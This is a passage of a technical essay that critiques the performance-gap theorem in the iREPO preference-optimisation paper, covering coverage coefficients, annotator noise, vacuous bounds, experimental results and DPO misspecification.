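Suppose the labels are exact, and let $e(y)$ be the error in the implicit reward of response $y$. The error on a pair is then $e(y_1)-e(y_2)$, and its average square over two independent draws is twice the variance of $e$. For a single prompt, $C^{(t)}$ is therefore the largest possible ratio of the variance of $e$ under $\pi^*$ to its variance under the sampler.

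In the earlier example of three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the best policy produces the third response 67% of the time. Suppose the implicit reward is wrong only for that response. If a policy produces it with probability $q$, the variance of the error is proportional to $q(1-q)$. This is about 0.22 for both the best policy and the reference policy, which produces the response a third of the time, so the ratio of the two variances is about 1. Other patterns of error can make the ratio slightly larger, but its supremum, $C$, is 1.11, so the reference policy is an almost ideal sampler here. If the sampler produced the third response only 1% of the time, the variance under the sampler would be 0.0099 and $C$ would be at least 22. Getting the same limit from the bound would then take about twenty times as many pairs.

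If the sampler never produces the third response, a policy that is wrong only about that response makes the denominator zero and the numerator positive, so $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. This could happen with a large network, which can usually fit the same training pairs in many ways, some of which could leave it wrong about responses it was not trained on.

The ratio is undefined (0/0) at a perfect fit, and realizability guarantees that a setting with a perfect fit exists. Excluding perfect fits from the supremum solves this, because the policy's error is zero there and needs no bound. The supremum still includes settings close to a perfect fit, where the ratio can be as large as for any other error, so the coefficient need not approach 1 as training improves.

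*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) contains a similar bound for a method in which a response's reward is its chance of beating a response from the current policy. In each round, the method has an ideal next policy, and the theorem limits the distance between this and the policy that training returns. With $m$ pairs, a class $\Pi$ of candidate policies and rewards bounded by $R_{\max}$, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi_{t+1},\pi^\star_{t+1}\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{\mathfrak{C}_t\,R_{\max}^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}\right).$$

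The square root of the right side falls at the same rate as the second term in Theorem 4.5, but the formula shows the quantities that Le and colleagues leave inside the $O$. Its coverage coefficient is also a ratio of two average squared errors. The informal statement evaluates the ratio only at the policy that training returns, so a policy that training would never return cannot make it infinite. However, this means nobody can calculate the coefficient before training. The formal version in the appendix removes the learned policy from the definition.

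The left sides also differ. *Direct Nash Optimization* bounds a distance between policies, while Theorem 4.5 bounds an error in predicted votes on responses from the best policy, $\pi^*$. Suppose $\pi^*$ gives responses A and B a probability of 49.5% each and a bad response C 1%, with $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that treats all three equally. A policy that gives A and B 5% each and C 90% predicts the vote between A and B correctly. It is badly wrong about C, but C appears in only 2% of the informative pairs and ties that $\pi^*$ generates. The average error in predicted votes is therefore 0.018, while the distance between the two policies is 0.89.

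Training on pairs from the reference policy would rule out this bad policy, since a third of the sampled responses would be C, but the left side of Theorem 4.5 would not rule it out. *Direct Nash Optimization* avoids the problem by taking one response in the numerator from the ideal policy and the other from the learned policy, so a response that the learned policy produces too often counts heavily.

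### Which assumptions remain

The performance-gap theorem in the iREPO paper is stated under Assumption 4.1, although the abstract describes the result as holding "without such assumptions", meaning the ideal ones. The theorem's statement omits the other two numbered assumptions, but some unnumbered ones remain.

| Assumption | In Lemma 4.4 | In Theorem 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Some policy has zero expected loss (4.1) | Required | Required |
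| Enough annotators for exact vote shares (4.2) | Required | Replaced by the $1/\sqrt h$ term |
| A round in which the policy hardly changes (4.3) | Required | Replaced by $C^{(t)}$, but still used to define $\pi^*$ |
| Unlimited sampled pairs | Required | Replaced by the $1/\sqrt m$ rate |
| Bradley-Terry preferences | Implied by 4.1 and 4.2 | Implied for the panel's votes by 4.1 |
| An exact minimiser of the loss | Required | Required, on the $m$ pairs |
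| Bounded log-odds | Finite values are enough | Required for the least-squares rate |

The benchmark policy still depends on assumptions that the theorem seems to drop. Le and colleagues define $\pi^*$ as the optimal policy from Lemma 4.4, which exists only if a round satisfies all the lemma's conditions, including 4.2 and 4.3. This policy is also not necessarily the best one for the true reward, as the example with a missing response showed.

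This is easy to repair, because the proof uses no property of $\pi^*$. It works for pairs from any distribution, as long as the same distribution appears in the numerator of $C^{(t)}$. One can therefore take $\pi^*$ to be the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective for the true reward. The coefficient may then be larger, but the benchmark no longer depends on the lemma.

The proof also assumes an exact minimiser only for convenience. In the general version of the least-squares result, *Uniform Convergence* allows a training loss that exceeds the minimum by $\epsilon'$, which adds $2\epsilon'$ to the bound on the expected squared error. In Theorem 4.5 this would add at most $\tfrac14\sqrt{2C^{(t)}\epsilon'}$. Under Assumption 4.1 the minimum training loss is zero, so $\epsilon'$ is the loss at the end of training, which a developer can read from the training log. If it stays well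 above zero, either the optimiser has not finished or Assumption 4.1 is false.

No small change of this kind removes the realizability assumption, and a model that cannot fit its targets needs a different bound. The theorem holds for each round separately, with that round's coefficient $C^{(t)}$, and does not imply that the coefficient falls from one round to the next.

### Can a policy fit noisy votes perfectly?

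Assumption 4.1 is hard to satisfy with a finite number of annotators. If the sampler produces the same pair twice and different panels vote 8–2 and 7–3, the targets are 1.39 and 0.85. No policy can match both targets, so the expected loss cannot be zero.

One possible solution is to use a fixed panel of AI annotators that always give the same verdict on the same pair. The vote share is then a definite function of the pair, and a policy might fit it. But implicit reward differences add along a chain of comparisons, so the odds must multiply. If A beats B by 2:1 and B beats C by 2:1, A must beat C by 4:1, which is impossible with nine votes.

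Most of Le and colleagues' experiments use nine AI annotators. Leaving unanimous votes aside, the winning odds on a pair can then only be 5:4, 6:3, 7:2 or 8:1, and no product of two of these equals a third. So when nine annotators vote directly on pairs, no policy can exactly fit the votes on any three responses to a prompt. The gaps between possible vote shares vanish only with an unlimited number of annotators. Read literally, Assumption 4.1 therefore brings back Assumption 4.2, which the theorem was supposed to do without.

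Learning theory normally uses "realizability" for a weaker assumption. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a regression problem is realizable if the model class contains the function that gives the average label for each input. Individual labels may scatter around this average, so the lowest possible loss is the variance of the noise. Only the excess over that minimum falls at the rate $1/m$. This excess equals the average squared distance between the model's prediction and the average label.

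The proof of Theorem 4.5 still holds after this change if the average log-odds replace $\operatorname{logit}\mathcal{P}^h$ in the policy's error and in the coverage coefficient. The panel's error then becomes the difference between the average log-odds and the population's log-odds. This fix requires the average to be finite, which it is not for the loss in the first version of the paper.

### Unanimous votes

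A unanimous vote, such as 10–0, has infinite log-odds and so makes the loss infinite. If 80% of the population prefers A to B, a panel of ten is unanimous 11% of the time. A larger panel is unanimous less often, but the probability is never zero as long as the annotators vote independently and the population is not itself unanimous. The expected loss is therefore infinite for every policy, so Assumption 4.1 fails however large $h$ is, and $C^{(t)}$ becomes a ratio of two infinite numbers.

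The least-squares theorem excludes this case, because both *Uniform Convergence* and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* require labels and predictions to lie in a bounded interval. The problem is worst for the comparisons on which annotators agree most, which are often the ones with the clearest information about quality.

A standard remedy is to add half a vote to each side before taking the log-odds. A 10–0 vote then gives a target of $\log(10.5/0.5)$, or 3.04, and an 8–2 vote gives 1.22 instead of 1.39. In the sky example, the average target over many panels of ten is 1.375, which is 0.011 below the population's log-odds of 1.386. Individual targets still vary around this average, so no policy can have an expected loss below 0.60 on this pair. With enough pairs, however, the policy can come close to the average, and the 0.011 difference changes the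 predicted vote by less than half a percentage point.

*Direct Nash Optimization* does not need this remedy. Its rewards are win rates between 0 and 1, so two of them differ by at most 1, and the target for a pair lies between $\sigma(-1)$ and $\sigma(1)$, or about 27% and 73%. The method also has no annotator term, but only because its theoretical version takes the exact preference probabilities as input. The practical version estimates them from samples.

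### The strongest and weakest responses

The later version of iREPO trains on the strongest and weakest of several responses, with targets computed by Zermelo's method. Its appendix repeats the proof with $y_1$ and $y_2$ renamed as the strongest and weakest responses. The new method affects the proof in three places, all where it deals with the panel's error or the data distribution.

The step still treats the label as the share of $h$ votes on one pair, although the label now comes from votes on all the pairs. If the population follows the Bradley-Terry model, this does little harm, because the estimated strengths use more votes and converge to the true ones. If it doesn't, the label can converge to the wrong value. Suppose 80% of the population prefers A to B, 80% prefers B to C, and 90% prefers A to C. As the panel grows, Zermelo's method estimates the share preferring A to C at 92.3%,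 so an error of 2.3 percentage points remains even with unlimited annotators. In the first version of the method, the vote share on A and C would converge to 90%, whether or not the model held.

Selection causes another error because the same votes determine both which pair to train on and its target. A pair is more likely to be chosen when the votes happen to exaggerate the difference between its responses, so the average target among the chosen pairs is too large. The $1/(2\sqrt h)$ limit applies only to pairs chosen without looking at the votes. Selection also removes pairs of middling responses from the training data, so the coverage coefficient has to compare the chosen pairs with the pairs the benchmark policy would generate.

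Unanimous votes also remain a problem. The algorithm uses Mark Newman's faster variant of Zermelo's update, which divides each response's weighted wins by its weighted losses. If a response never loses a vote, the first update divides by zero. Even with Zermelo's original update, which can handle some unanimous votes, picking the strongest and weakest responses favours cases in which one of them won or lost every vote.

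### Is the annotator term necessary?

Theorem 4.5 suggests that a developer with few annotators per pair cannot learn the population's preferences, however many pairs there are. With one annotator, the first term of its bound never falls below a constant. This limit comes from the proof, which compares the policy with the panel and the panel with the population. The second comparison treats each pair separately, so errors on different pairs cannot cancel.

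Suppose the pair A and B from the sky example appears 1,000 times, each time with one new annotator, and 800 of them prefer A. For iREPO, every target is plus or minus infinity. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed votes most probable, has no such difficulty. It minimises

$$-800\log\sigma(R) - 200\log\big(1-\sigma(R)\big),$$

and the minimum is at $R=\log 4$, the same value that a single panel voting 800–200 would give. The typical error in the vote share is about 0.013, although no occurrence of the pair had more than one vote.

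Real training pairs are nearly all different, but the same network has to predict the votes on all of them, so a vote on one pair is also evidence about others. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* states the general result. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a finite class of models that each assign a probability to every possible vote, and suppose that it contains the true probabilities. If each of $m$ independent pairs has one vote, maximum likelihood satisfies

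$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_H^2(\hat f,f^*)\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{\log|\mathcal{F}|}{m}.$$

$D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of $(\sqrt{P}-\sqrt{Q})^2$ over the outcomes, averaged over pairs. The symbol $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor. Since the total variation distance is never larger than $D_H$, the average error in predicted votes is of order $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{F}|/m}$. The bound does not contain $h$, and one vote per pair is enough for the error to go to zero as $m$ grows.

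The loss in this theorem is the one DPO uses, so DPO can have a guarantee without an annotator term. That guarantee needs its own form of realizability, under which the Bradley-Terry model holds and some policy in the class implies the population's exact preference probabilities. Unlike Assumption 4.1, this is compatible with noisy votes, because the model has to match the probability of each vote rather than the vote itself. The guarantee also depends on the class being limited. If every pair had its own free parameter, votes on one pair would give no information about another, and the example from Azar and colleagues in which three annotators happen to agree would apply to each pair separately.

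More annotators per pair still reduce the noise, and they may be cheaper than new responses. But the $1/\sqrt h$ term comes from this proof and from building targets out of each panel's votes. The coverage coefficient is harder to avoid, because the maximum-likelihood bound also applies only to pairs from the training distribution and gives no guarantee for responses that the sampler never produces.

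## How large is the gap with realistic numbers, and do the experiments test it?

Theorem 4.5 bounds an average difference between two probabilities, which can never exceed 1. A bound above 1 is vacuous because it holds for every policy. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the vacuous bounds common for language models largely to the models' number of parameters. Even a bound between 0.5 and 1 is of little use for Theorem 4.5, because the untrained reference policy implies a 50% vote on every pair and so is never wrong by more than 0.5.

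The calculations below use the version of the theorem with explicit constants,

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt h} + \frac{M}{4}\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\ln(N/\delta)}{m}},$$

and take $h$, $m$ and the length of responses from the experiments of Le and colleagues: nine annotators, 15,000 prompts per round for the larger model, and responses of up to 512 tokens. The values of $M$, $N$ and $C$ are illustrative assumptions, with $\delta=0.05$.

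### Annotators

| Annotators per pair | First term, $1/(2\sqrt h)$ | Average error if the population is evenly divided | Chance of a unanimous vote if 90% prefer one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 59% |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 39% |
| 15 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 21% |
| 21 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 11% |
| 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.008 | almost 0 |

The first term is large, but a sharper proof of this step would reduce it only a little, because it is already close to the true error of a panel in the worst case. In the sky example with $\beta=1$, the best policy produces one A and one B in 40% of pairs, and the untrained policy's vote is wrong by 0.3 on those. Its average error is therefore 0.12, which is below the theorem's bound of 0.17 for a trained policy with nine annotators.

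Reducing the term to 0.01 would take 37.5 million votes on 15,000 pairs. At the prices Le and colleagues list, each round would cost about \$11 million with human annotators or \$200,000 with an annotator based on GPT-4 Turbo.

The last column shows how often iREPO's original loss has an infinite target. Adding half a vote to each side gives a target of 2.94 for a 9–0 vote, 1.73 for 8–1 and 1.10 for 7–2. If 90% of the population prefers A, the average target over many panels of nine is 2.03, while the true log-odds are 2.20. A policy that learned this average would predict a vote of 88.4%, and extra pairs would not remove this error of 1.6 percentage points. The error grows as the population becomes more one-sided, and at 99% agreement the predicted vote is 94.5%.

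### Sampled pairs

With half a vote added to each side, the targets from nine annotators lie between −2.94 and 2.94. If the policy's reward differences stay in the same range, $M$ is 5.9.

For $N$, the number of candidate policies, we need the number of trained parameters. Le and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the network and trains small matrices added to its layers. At their setting for Mistral-7B (rank 128), adapters on the attention layers alone would have about $10^8$ parameters. If each is a 16-bit number, there are $2^{1.6\times10^9}$ possible adapters and $\ln N$ is about $1.1\times10^9$. Even with perfect coverage, $C=1$, the second term is then

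$$\frac{5.9}{4}\sqrt{\frac{2\times1.1\times10^9}{15{,}000}} \approx 570.$$

Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 480 billion pairs.

This count is crude because it treats every pattern of bits as a policy that training might return. A subtler measure of flexibility would give a smaller number, but the reduction would have to be huge. With 15,000 pairs, the term falls to 0.1 only if $N$ is about $2^{46}$, which would mean that the trained policy can be specified in 46 bits, less than the storage for three of the adapter's parameters.

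### Coverage of long responses

The probability a language model gives a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences per token compound. If the benchmark policy $\pi^*$ gives each token of a 500-token answer 1.01 times the probability that the sampler does, for example 50.5% instead of 50%, the whole answer is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145, times as likely under $\pi^*$. With a factor of 1.1 per token, it is about $5\times10^{20}$ times as likely.

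With exact labels, $C$ is at most the largest such ratio over all responses. It comes close to that ratio if the answer is rare under both policies and some parameter setting is wrong about that answer alone. If $C$ is 145, the second term is multiplied by 12, rising from 570 to about 6,800. The larger ratio multiplies it by 22 billion. A real network is unlikely to be wrong about exactly one answer, because the same parameters also produce similar answers, so its $C$ may be far smaller. But nobody knows how to compute $C$ for a large network, because it is a supremum over all parameter settings.

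The penalty weight $\beta$ also matters, and Le and colleagues set it very low, at 0.001. At that value, a score difference of 0.01, which means the higher-scoring response is preferred 50.25% of the time, multiplies the relative probability of the two responses by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The best policy therefore concentrates on top-scoring responses that the starting model may hardly ever produce.

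A small $\beta$ can also make the theorem's left side small even for an untrained policy. At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy in the sky example almost always produces A twice, and two copies of A tie. The untrained policy predicts ties correctly, so its average error on these pairs is below one in a million, compared with 0.12 at $\beta=1$.

### What the experiments measured

Le and colleagues trained two open models, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B. Both first received supervised fine-tuning on dialogues, followed by three iterations of iREPO. The baselines were DPO and IPO. The main results are average scores, in per cent, on five standard tests of science questions, common sense, general knowledge and truthfulness:

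| Method | Phi-2 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 62.61 | 63.95 |
| DPO | 64.35 | 67.79 |
| IPO | 64.14 | 67.19 |
| iREPO-0 | 64.78 | 68.96 |
| iREPO-1 | 65.15 | 69.60 |
| iREPO-2 | 65.37 | 70.19 |

iREPO beats both baselines from its opening iteration, and the average rises each time. However, iREPO-0 does not follow the algorithm in the theorem. It trains on responses from an existing dataset, UltraFeedback, and computes its targets from the quality scores in that dataset, with no panel of annotators and no responses from the model itself. This iteration accounts for about four fifths of the total gain on both models. The two iterations that do match the theorem add 0.59 points for Phi-2 and 1.23 for Mistral-7B.

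About half of the total gain comes from one test, TruthfulQA, on which Mistral-7B's score rises from 38.88 to 55.47. Le and colleagues list TruthfulQA among the sources of UltraFeedback's prompts, so this score may partly reflect training on the test's own questions. DPO and IPO used the same dataset, but their TruthfulQA scores rose less.

The other evaluation is MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which GPT-4 judges the answers. Counting a tie as half a win, iREPO-2 won 63.1% of its matches on Mistral-7B, against 55.0% for DPO and 32.1% for IPO. On Phi-2 the figures are 52.5%, 51.6% and 45.9%. With 318 matches, chance alone produces errors of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 0.9-point gap between iREPO-2 and DPO on Phi-2 could be due to chance.

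The table for these matches contains mistakes. The win rates match the counts only if the "Tie" and "Loss" columns are swapped, so about two thirds of iREPO-2's matches on Phi-2 were ties. The table also lists DPO on Mistral-7B with grades of 5.07 and 5.46 for the two turns but an average of 5.03, which is impossible if the average covers only those turns.

The first version of the paper uses commercial models such as GPT-4 as annotators. The later version uses open-source ranking models and also chooses its training pairs differently. The two versions report the same scores on the benchmarks they share.

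### Five annotators or twenty-one

One experiment directly varies a quantity in the theorem, the number of AI annotators. Le and colleagues repeated the last iteration with panels of 5, 9, 15 and 21 annotators, all judging the same responses. The bound's first term halves over this range, from 0.22 to 0.11. Benchmark performance hardly changed, and was slightly better with nine annotators than with the other panel sizes.

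This doesn't contradict the theorem, since an upper bound on the error can fall while the error itself stays the same. The experiment also had little room to show an effect, because it changed only the last iteration, which added 0.22 points on Phi-2 and 0.59 on Mistral-7B in the main results. A network trained on thousands of pairs can also average out the noise in individual votes, as maximum likelihood does with one vote per pair.

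Another possible reason is that the annotators are not independent. The eight automatic annotators in the first version's list include four built on GPT-4 Turbo, two on Claude and one on ChatGPT, while the last always picks the longer response. A panel of 21 has to reuse the same few models with different settings. If the votes of any two annotators have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the vote share is

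$$\mathcal{P}^*(1-\mathcal{P}^*)\Big[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{h}\Big],$$

which does not go to zero as $h$ grows. With an illustrative $\rho$ of 0.3 and an evenly divided population, the typical error falls only from 0.33 with five annotators to 0.29 with 21. The theorem assumes independent annotators, so its first term does not apply to such a panel.

### Why benchmark scores do not measure the gap

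The left side of Theorem 4.5 depends on the votes that the policy's implicit rewards imply. Multiple-choice tests and MT-Bench don't involve these rewards. The multiple-choice tests check whether a model gives a high probability to the right option, and MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to judge generated text.

For a fixed policy, changing $\beta$ can change the error without changing any benchmark score. Suppose the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of a trained policy is 50 higher for response A than for response B. With $\beta=0.001$, the implicit reward difference is 0.05 and the implied vote for A is 51%. With $\beta=0.1$, the implied vote is 99%. If 80% of the population prefers A, the error is 0.29 with the smaller $\beta$ and 0.19 with the larger one, even though the network and its benchmark scores are the same.

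The same arithmetic gives reason to doubt that the trained models fit their targets well. An 8–1 vote has log-odds of 2.08. At $\beta=0.001$, matching it takes a log-ratio difference of about 2,080 between two responses of at most 512 tokens each. If the whole change fell on the losing response, training would have to make each of its tokens nearly 60 times less likely on average. Le and colleagues trained for one pass over the data at a low learning rate, which probably doesn't move a model that far. The models may have improved because reducing the loss moved them in a good direction, without bringing them near the minimum that the theorem is about.

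A direct test would collect many votes on fresh pairs and compare them with the implied votes. Nobody can sample from the best policy, so the pairs would have to come from the sampler. The test would therefore cover the effects of $h$ and $m$ but not of $C$.

### Bounds that are not vacuous

Some recent bounds for neural networks do give informative numbers. Most of them replace the count of possible parameter settings with the length of a code for the setting that training found. A bound that holds for every candidate setting at once must divide the failure probability $\delta$ among them. Dividing it equally among $N$ candidates adds $\ln N$ to the bound's complexity term for each one. If candidates with shorter codes get larger shares, the added term for a candidate with a $K$-bit code is only about $K\ln 2$, however many others exist. This is an example of a PAC-Bayes bound, in which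 the added term depends on a weighting of the candidates fixed before anyone sees the data.

Such a bound requires the model to compress well. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that an earlier bound for the language model LLaMA 2 applies to a version with two bits per parameter and may not hold for the original. A bound can also be lower than the loss from random guessing and still be loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses a different measure of complexity, based on which internal features are active, and bounds the next-token loss of Gemma-2B at 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for random guessing and a measured loss of 6.43.

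The closest result for a fine-tuned policy comes from Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. They first trained a large adapter, then trained a tiny one with 3,984 parameters to imitate it, and rounded each parameter to one of five levels. The tiny adapter fits in 3,426 to 7,987 bits, depending on the task, and keeps 84–97% of the large adapter's accuracy. With probability 95%, its accuracy on new prompts from the same distribution is at most 6–11 percentage points below its measured accuracy. Standard LoRA adapters on the same model gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding.

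Their main penalty, for an adapter of $K$ bits, $m$ training prompts and $n$ sampled answers per prompt, is

$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{K\ln2+2\ln K+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For mathematics, $K$ is 7,726, $m$ is 456,285 and $n$ is 64, which gives a main penalty of 0.09. Estimating the accuracy from a subsample of 4,096 prompts adds 0.02. With the 15,000 prompts used in iREPO's experiments, the main penalty alone would be 0.48.

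Work on preference learning itself has mostly produced rates. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, bound the value lost by a trained policy at order $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ prompts, with unstated constants. They assume that the true reward is a linear function of known features and is available during training. Another of their theorems gives, with explicit constants, a number of prompts that makes the true parameters the only solution, under a stronger assumption on coverage. With 4,096 features (the width of Mistral-7B's layers) and vectors of length at most 1, it requires at least $2\times10^{14}$ prompts. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proves a bound on how often a linear reward ranks a pair wrongly, but offers it only as intuition because its training method violates the assumptions.

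Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) come closer to the left side of Theorem 4.5 in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They bound the error of models that judge whether a response is safe, including the squared error of the predicted probability. Their smallest adapters take 80 bits, with two for each of 32 layers and 16 for a scale that all layers share. If such a judge got 10% of 15,000 training examples wrong, their formula would guarantee with 95% confidence an error rate of at most 13.2% on new examples.

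An 80-bit adapter would also reduce the second term of Theorem 4.5 to 0.13 at $C=1$, but the theorem would then require one of only $2^{80}$ adapters to fit every panel's votes exactly. The bound of Lamb and colleagues allows an imperfect fit, because it adds a penalty to the measured training error. However, it requires the model that writes the responses to stay fixed. Iterative preference optimisation changes that model every round, so each round would need a new certificate based on new labels.

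## What happens when the model cannot represent the best policy?

Theorem 4.5 still requires some policy in the model class to fit every target exactly. If none does, let $e^2$ be the smallest expected squared error in log-odds that any parameter setting achieves on the training distribution. Noisy votes would inflate $e^2$, so we define the target for each pair as the average log-odds over many panels of annotators.

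### The bound without realizability

Only the last step of the proof changes. Let $\hat L$ be the training loss of the policy that the developer keeps, and $L$ its expected loss. With $N$ candidate settings and errors of at most $M$, the earlier argument gives

$$L \;\le\; \hat L + M\sqrt{\frac{2L\ln(N/\delta)}{m}} \;\le\; 2\hat L + \frac{2M^2\ln(N/\delta)}{m}.$$

The second inequality holds because the square root of a product is at most the average of its two factors. A perfect fit has $\hat L=0$, which returns the old result. Otherwise $\hat L$ is at most the training loss of the best setting, which approaches $e^2$ as the number of pairs $m$ grows. So $L$ is of order $e^2+1/m$, and the second term of the theorem becomes of order

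$$\sqrt{C^{(t)}\,\big(e^2+1/m\big)}.$$

The factor of 2 comes from the short proof. With unlimited data, $L$ equals $e^2$ and the term is exactly $\tfrac{e}{4}\sqrt{C^{(t)}}$.

If $e=0.1$, the model fits the training distribution very well, because an error of 0.1 in log-odds changes a predicted vote probability by at most 2.5 percentage points. But if $C^{(t)}$ is 100, the term is $\tfrac14\sqrt{100\times0.01}=0.25$ in standard total variation. Another million pairs would not reduce it, but a model with half the error or a sampler with a quarter of the coverage coefficient would halve it.

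Under misspecification (the failure of realizability), the denominator of the coverage coefficient is at least $e^2$ for every parameter setting, so $C^{(t)}$ cannot exceed $M^2/e^2$, which is about 3,500 when $M=5.9$ and $e=0.1$. The coefficient is therefore finite even if the sampler never produces some response. At the limit, however, the term equals $M/4$, or about 1.5, which is vacuous.

### The best fit depends on what was sampled

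A misspecified model cannot match the preferences on every pair, so the policy it learns depends on how often each pair is compared. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes DPO as a projection. Among the implicit rewards that the policy class can express, DPO picks the one whose predicted preference probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons.

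The counterexample has one prompt and three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. The policy class has a single parameter $\theta$, and the three probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. With $\beta=1$, the implicit reward differences are $2\theta$ between responses 1 and 2, $\theta$ between 1 and 3, and $-\theta$ between 2 and 3. The true differences are −1, 1 and 2, so matching them requires $\theta=-0.5$, $\theta=1$ and $\theta=-2$ respectively.

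Gopalan and colleagues prove for large $\beta$ that DPO can go wrong here with unlimited data and an exact optimiser. The same thing happens at $\beta=1$:

| Policy | $\theta$ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Average reward | KL-regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
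| DPO, 90% of comparisons between 1 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.54, 0.16, 0.30 | 1.87 | 1.76 |
| Best policy in the class | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 2.42 | 2.15 |
| Best policy of any kind | none | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 2.58 | 2.31 |

In the third row, the remaining comparisons are split evenly between the other two pairs. Training on this data halves the probability of the best response and leaves the policy worse than the untrained reference. Training starts to make the policy worse than the reference once about 65% of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. The reference policy produces each response a third of the time, so poor coverage is not the cause.

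iREPO's squared loss has the same weakness. On the data with 90% of comparisons between responses 1 and 3, it gives $\theta=0.61$. Now let the next round draw its pairs from that policy, again with exact labels and no limit on data. The best fit moves to −0.20, and in the round after that to −0.60. The rewards and the reference policy are the same throughout. Each round changes the pairs, and with them the policy that training aims at.

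Studies of the preference data also find that DPO's solution depends on the data distribution. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and derives DPO's minimiser from the distributions of winning and losing responses. DPO raises the probability of responses that are more common among winners than losers, so it may reach a very different policy from RLHF. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), the misspecification is in the preference model, because different groups of people have different rewards. In a survey example about buying electric cars, shifting the sampling distribution by 0.2 in total variation changes which answer DPO's implicit ranking puts first, even with unlimited data covering every answer.

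Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair, AuxDPO. It adds a free number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset, which can absorb the part of the true reward that the policy class cannot express. A penalty keeps these numbers from absorbing anything that should move the policy. In the example, the true rewards split as

$$(2,\,3,\,1) = -0.5\times(1,-1,\,0) + (2.5,\;2.5,\;1).$$

The class can express the first part as an implicit reward, and the free numbers account for the second. All three pairs then fit exactly, so AuxDPO returns $\theta=-0.5$ regardless of how often each pair appears. This is close to the best policy in the class when $\beta$ is large, which is the case the theory covers. At $\beta=1$, its objective value is 2.12, compared with 2.15 for the best policy in the class.

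On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4% before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. The difference between DPO and AuxDPO was smaller after training on part of MMLU-Pro itself, with scores of 46.6% and 52.0%. AuxDPO's gains over DPO are consistent with misspecification but don't establish it as the cause, because AuxDPO's free numbers for individual responses can also absorb noisy labels.

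### Training a reward model first

RLHF, which fits its reward model first, then searches the policy class for the policy with the highest regularised value under that model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* works out what happens with unlimited data and exact optimisation when either class is too small:

| What the classes can represent | Result |
|---|---|
| True reward and best policy | RLHF and DPO both find the best policy |
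| True reward only | RLHF finds the best policy in its class; DPO may not |
| Best policy only | DPO finds the best policy; RLHF may not |
| Neither | Either may do better |

The counterexample for a weak policy class has three responses with rewards 12, 12 and 0, a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$. In this class, the log-probability of the bad response must equal the average of the log-probabilities of the two good ones, so a policy can suppress the bad response only by favouring one good response over the other. The class also caps the log-ratio between the two good responses at 4. RLHF, which is given the true rewards, favours one good response up to this limit. The resulting probabilities are 86.7%, 1.6% and 11.7% (or the same with the good responses swapped), for a value of 9.93.

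DPO stays at the reference policy, which has a value of 8.00. Comparisons between the two good responses are ties, which push the policy towards treating them equally. Comparisons with the bad response push it in opposite directions, because raising one good response above the bad one lowers the other below it, and these effects cancel at the uniform policy.

Sampling new responses does not always help. The paper repeats the example with online DPO and the PILAF sampler, and training again ends at the uniform policy. PILAF mixes pairs sampled from the current policy with pairs that take one response from a policy further from the reference and one from a policy closer to it. Sampling does help in another example, where the rewards are 24, 12 and 0 and the reward model has the same restrictions as the policy. RLHF and offline DPO reach the same policy, with a value of about 15.6, while online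 DPO on its own samples reaches 20.3.

The comparison reverses when the reward model is restricted instead of the policy. With rewards of 12, 12 and 0, the best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF leaves the reference policy unchanged, with a value of 8.00. DPO, whose policy is unrestricted, reaches 11.59.

In practice the policy is more likely than the reward model to be the weak part, because its target is more complicated. A reward model only has to score a finished answer. A policy has to choose the first token, and the right probability for that token depends on the rewards of all possible continuations and on how likely the reference policy is to write each of them. Learning the policy can therefore take more data even when both model classes are large enough. In a two-token task with $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward of the first token,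 a suitable reward estimator has a squared error of order $k\log d/n$ after $n$ comparisons. No estimator of DPO's implicit reward can do better than order $d/n$ in the worst case. The advantage can be modest. For $d=4{,}096$ and $k$ at 5% of that, the second rate is only about 2.4 times the first, ignoring constants.
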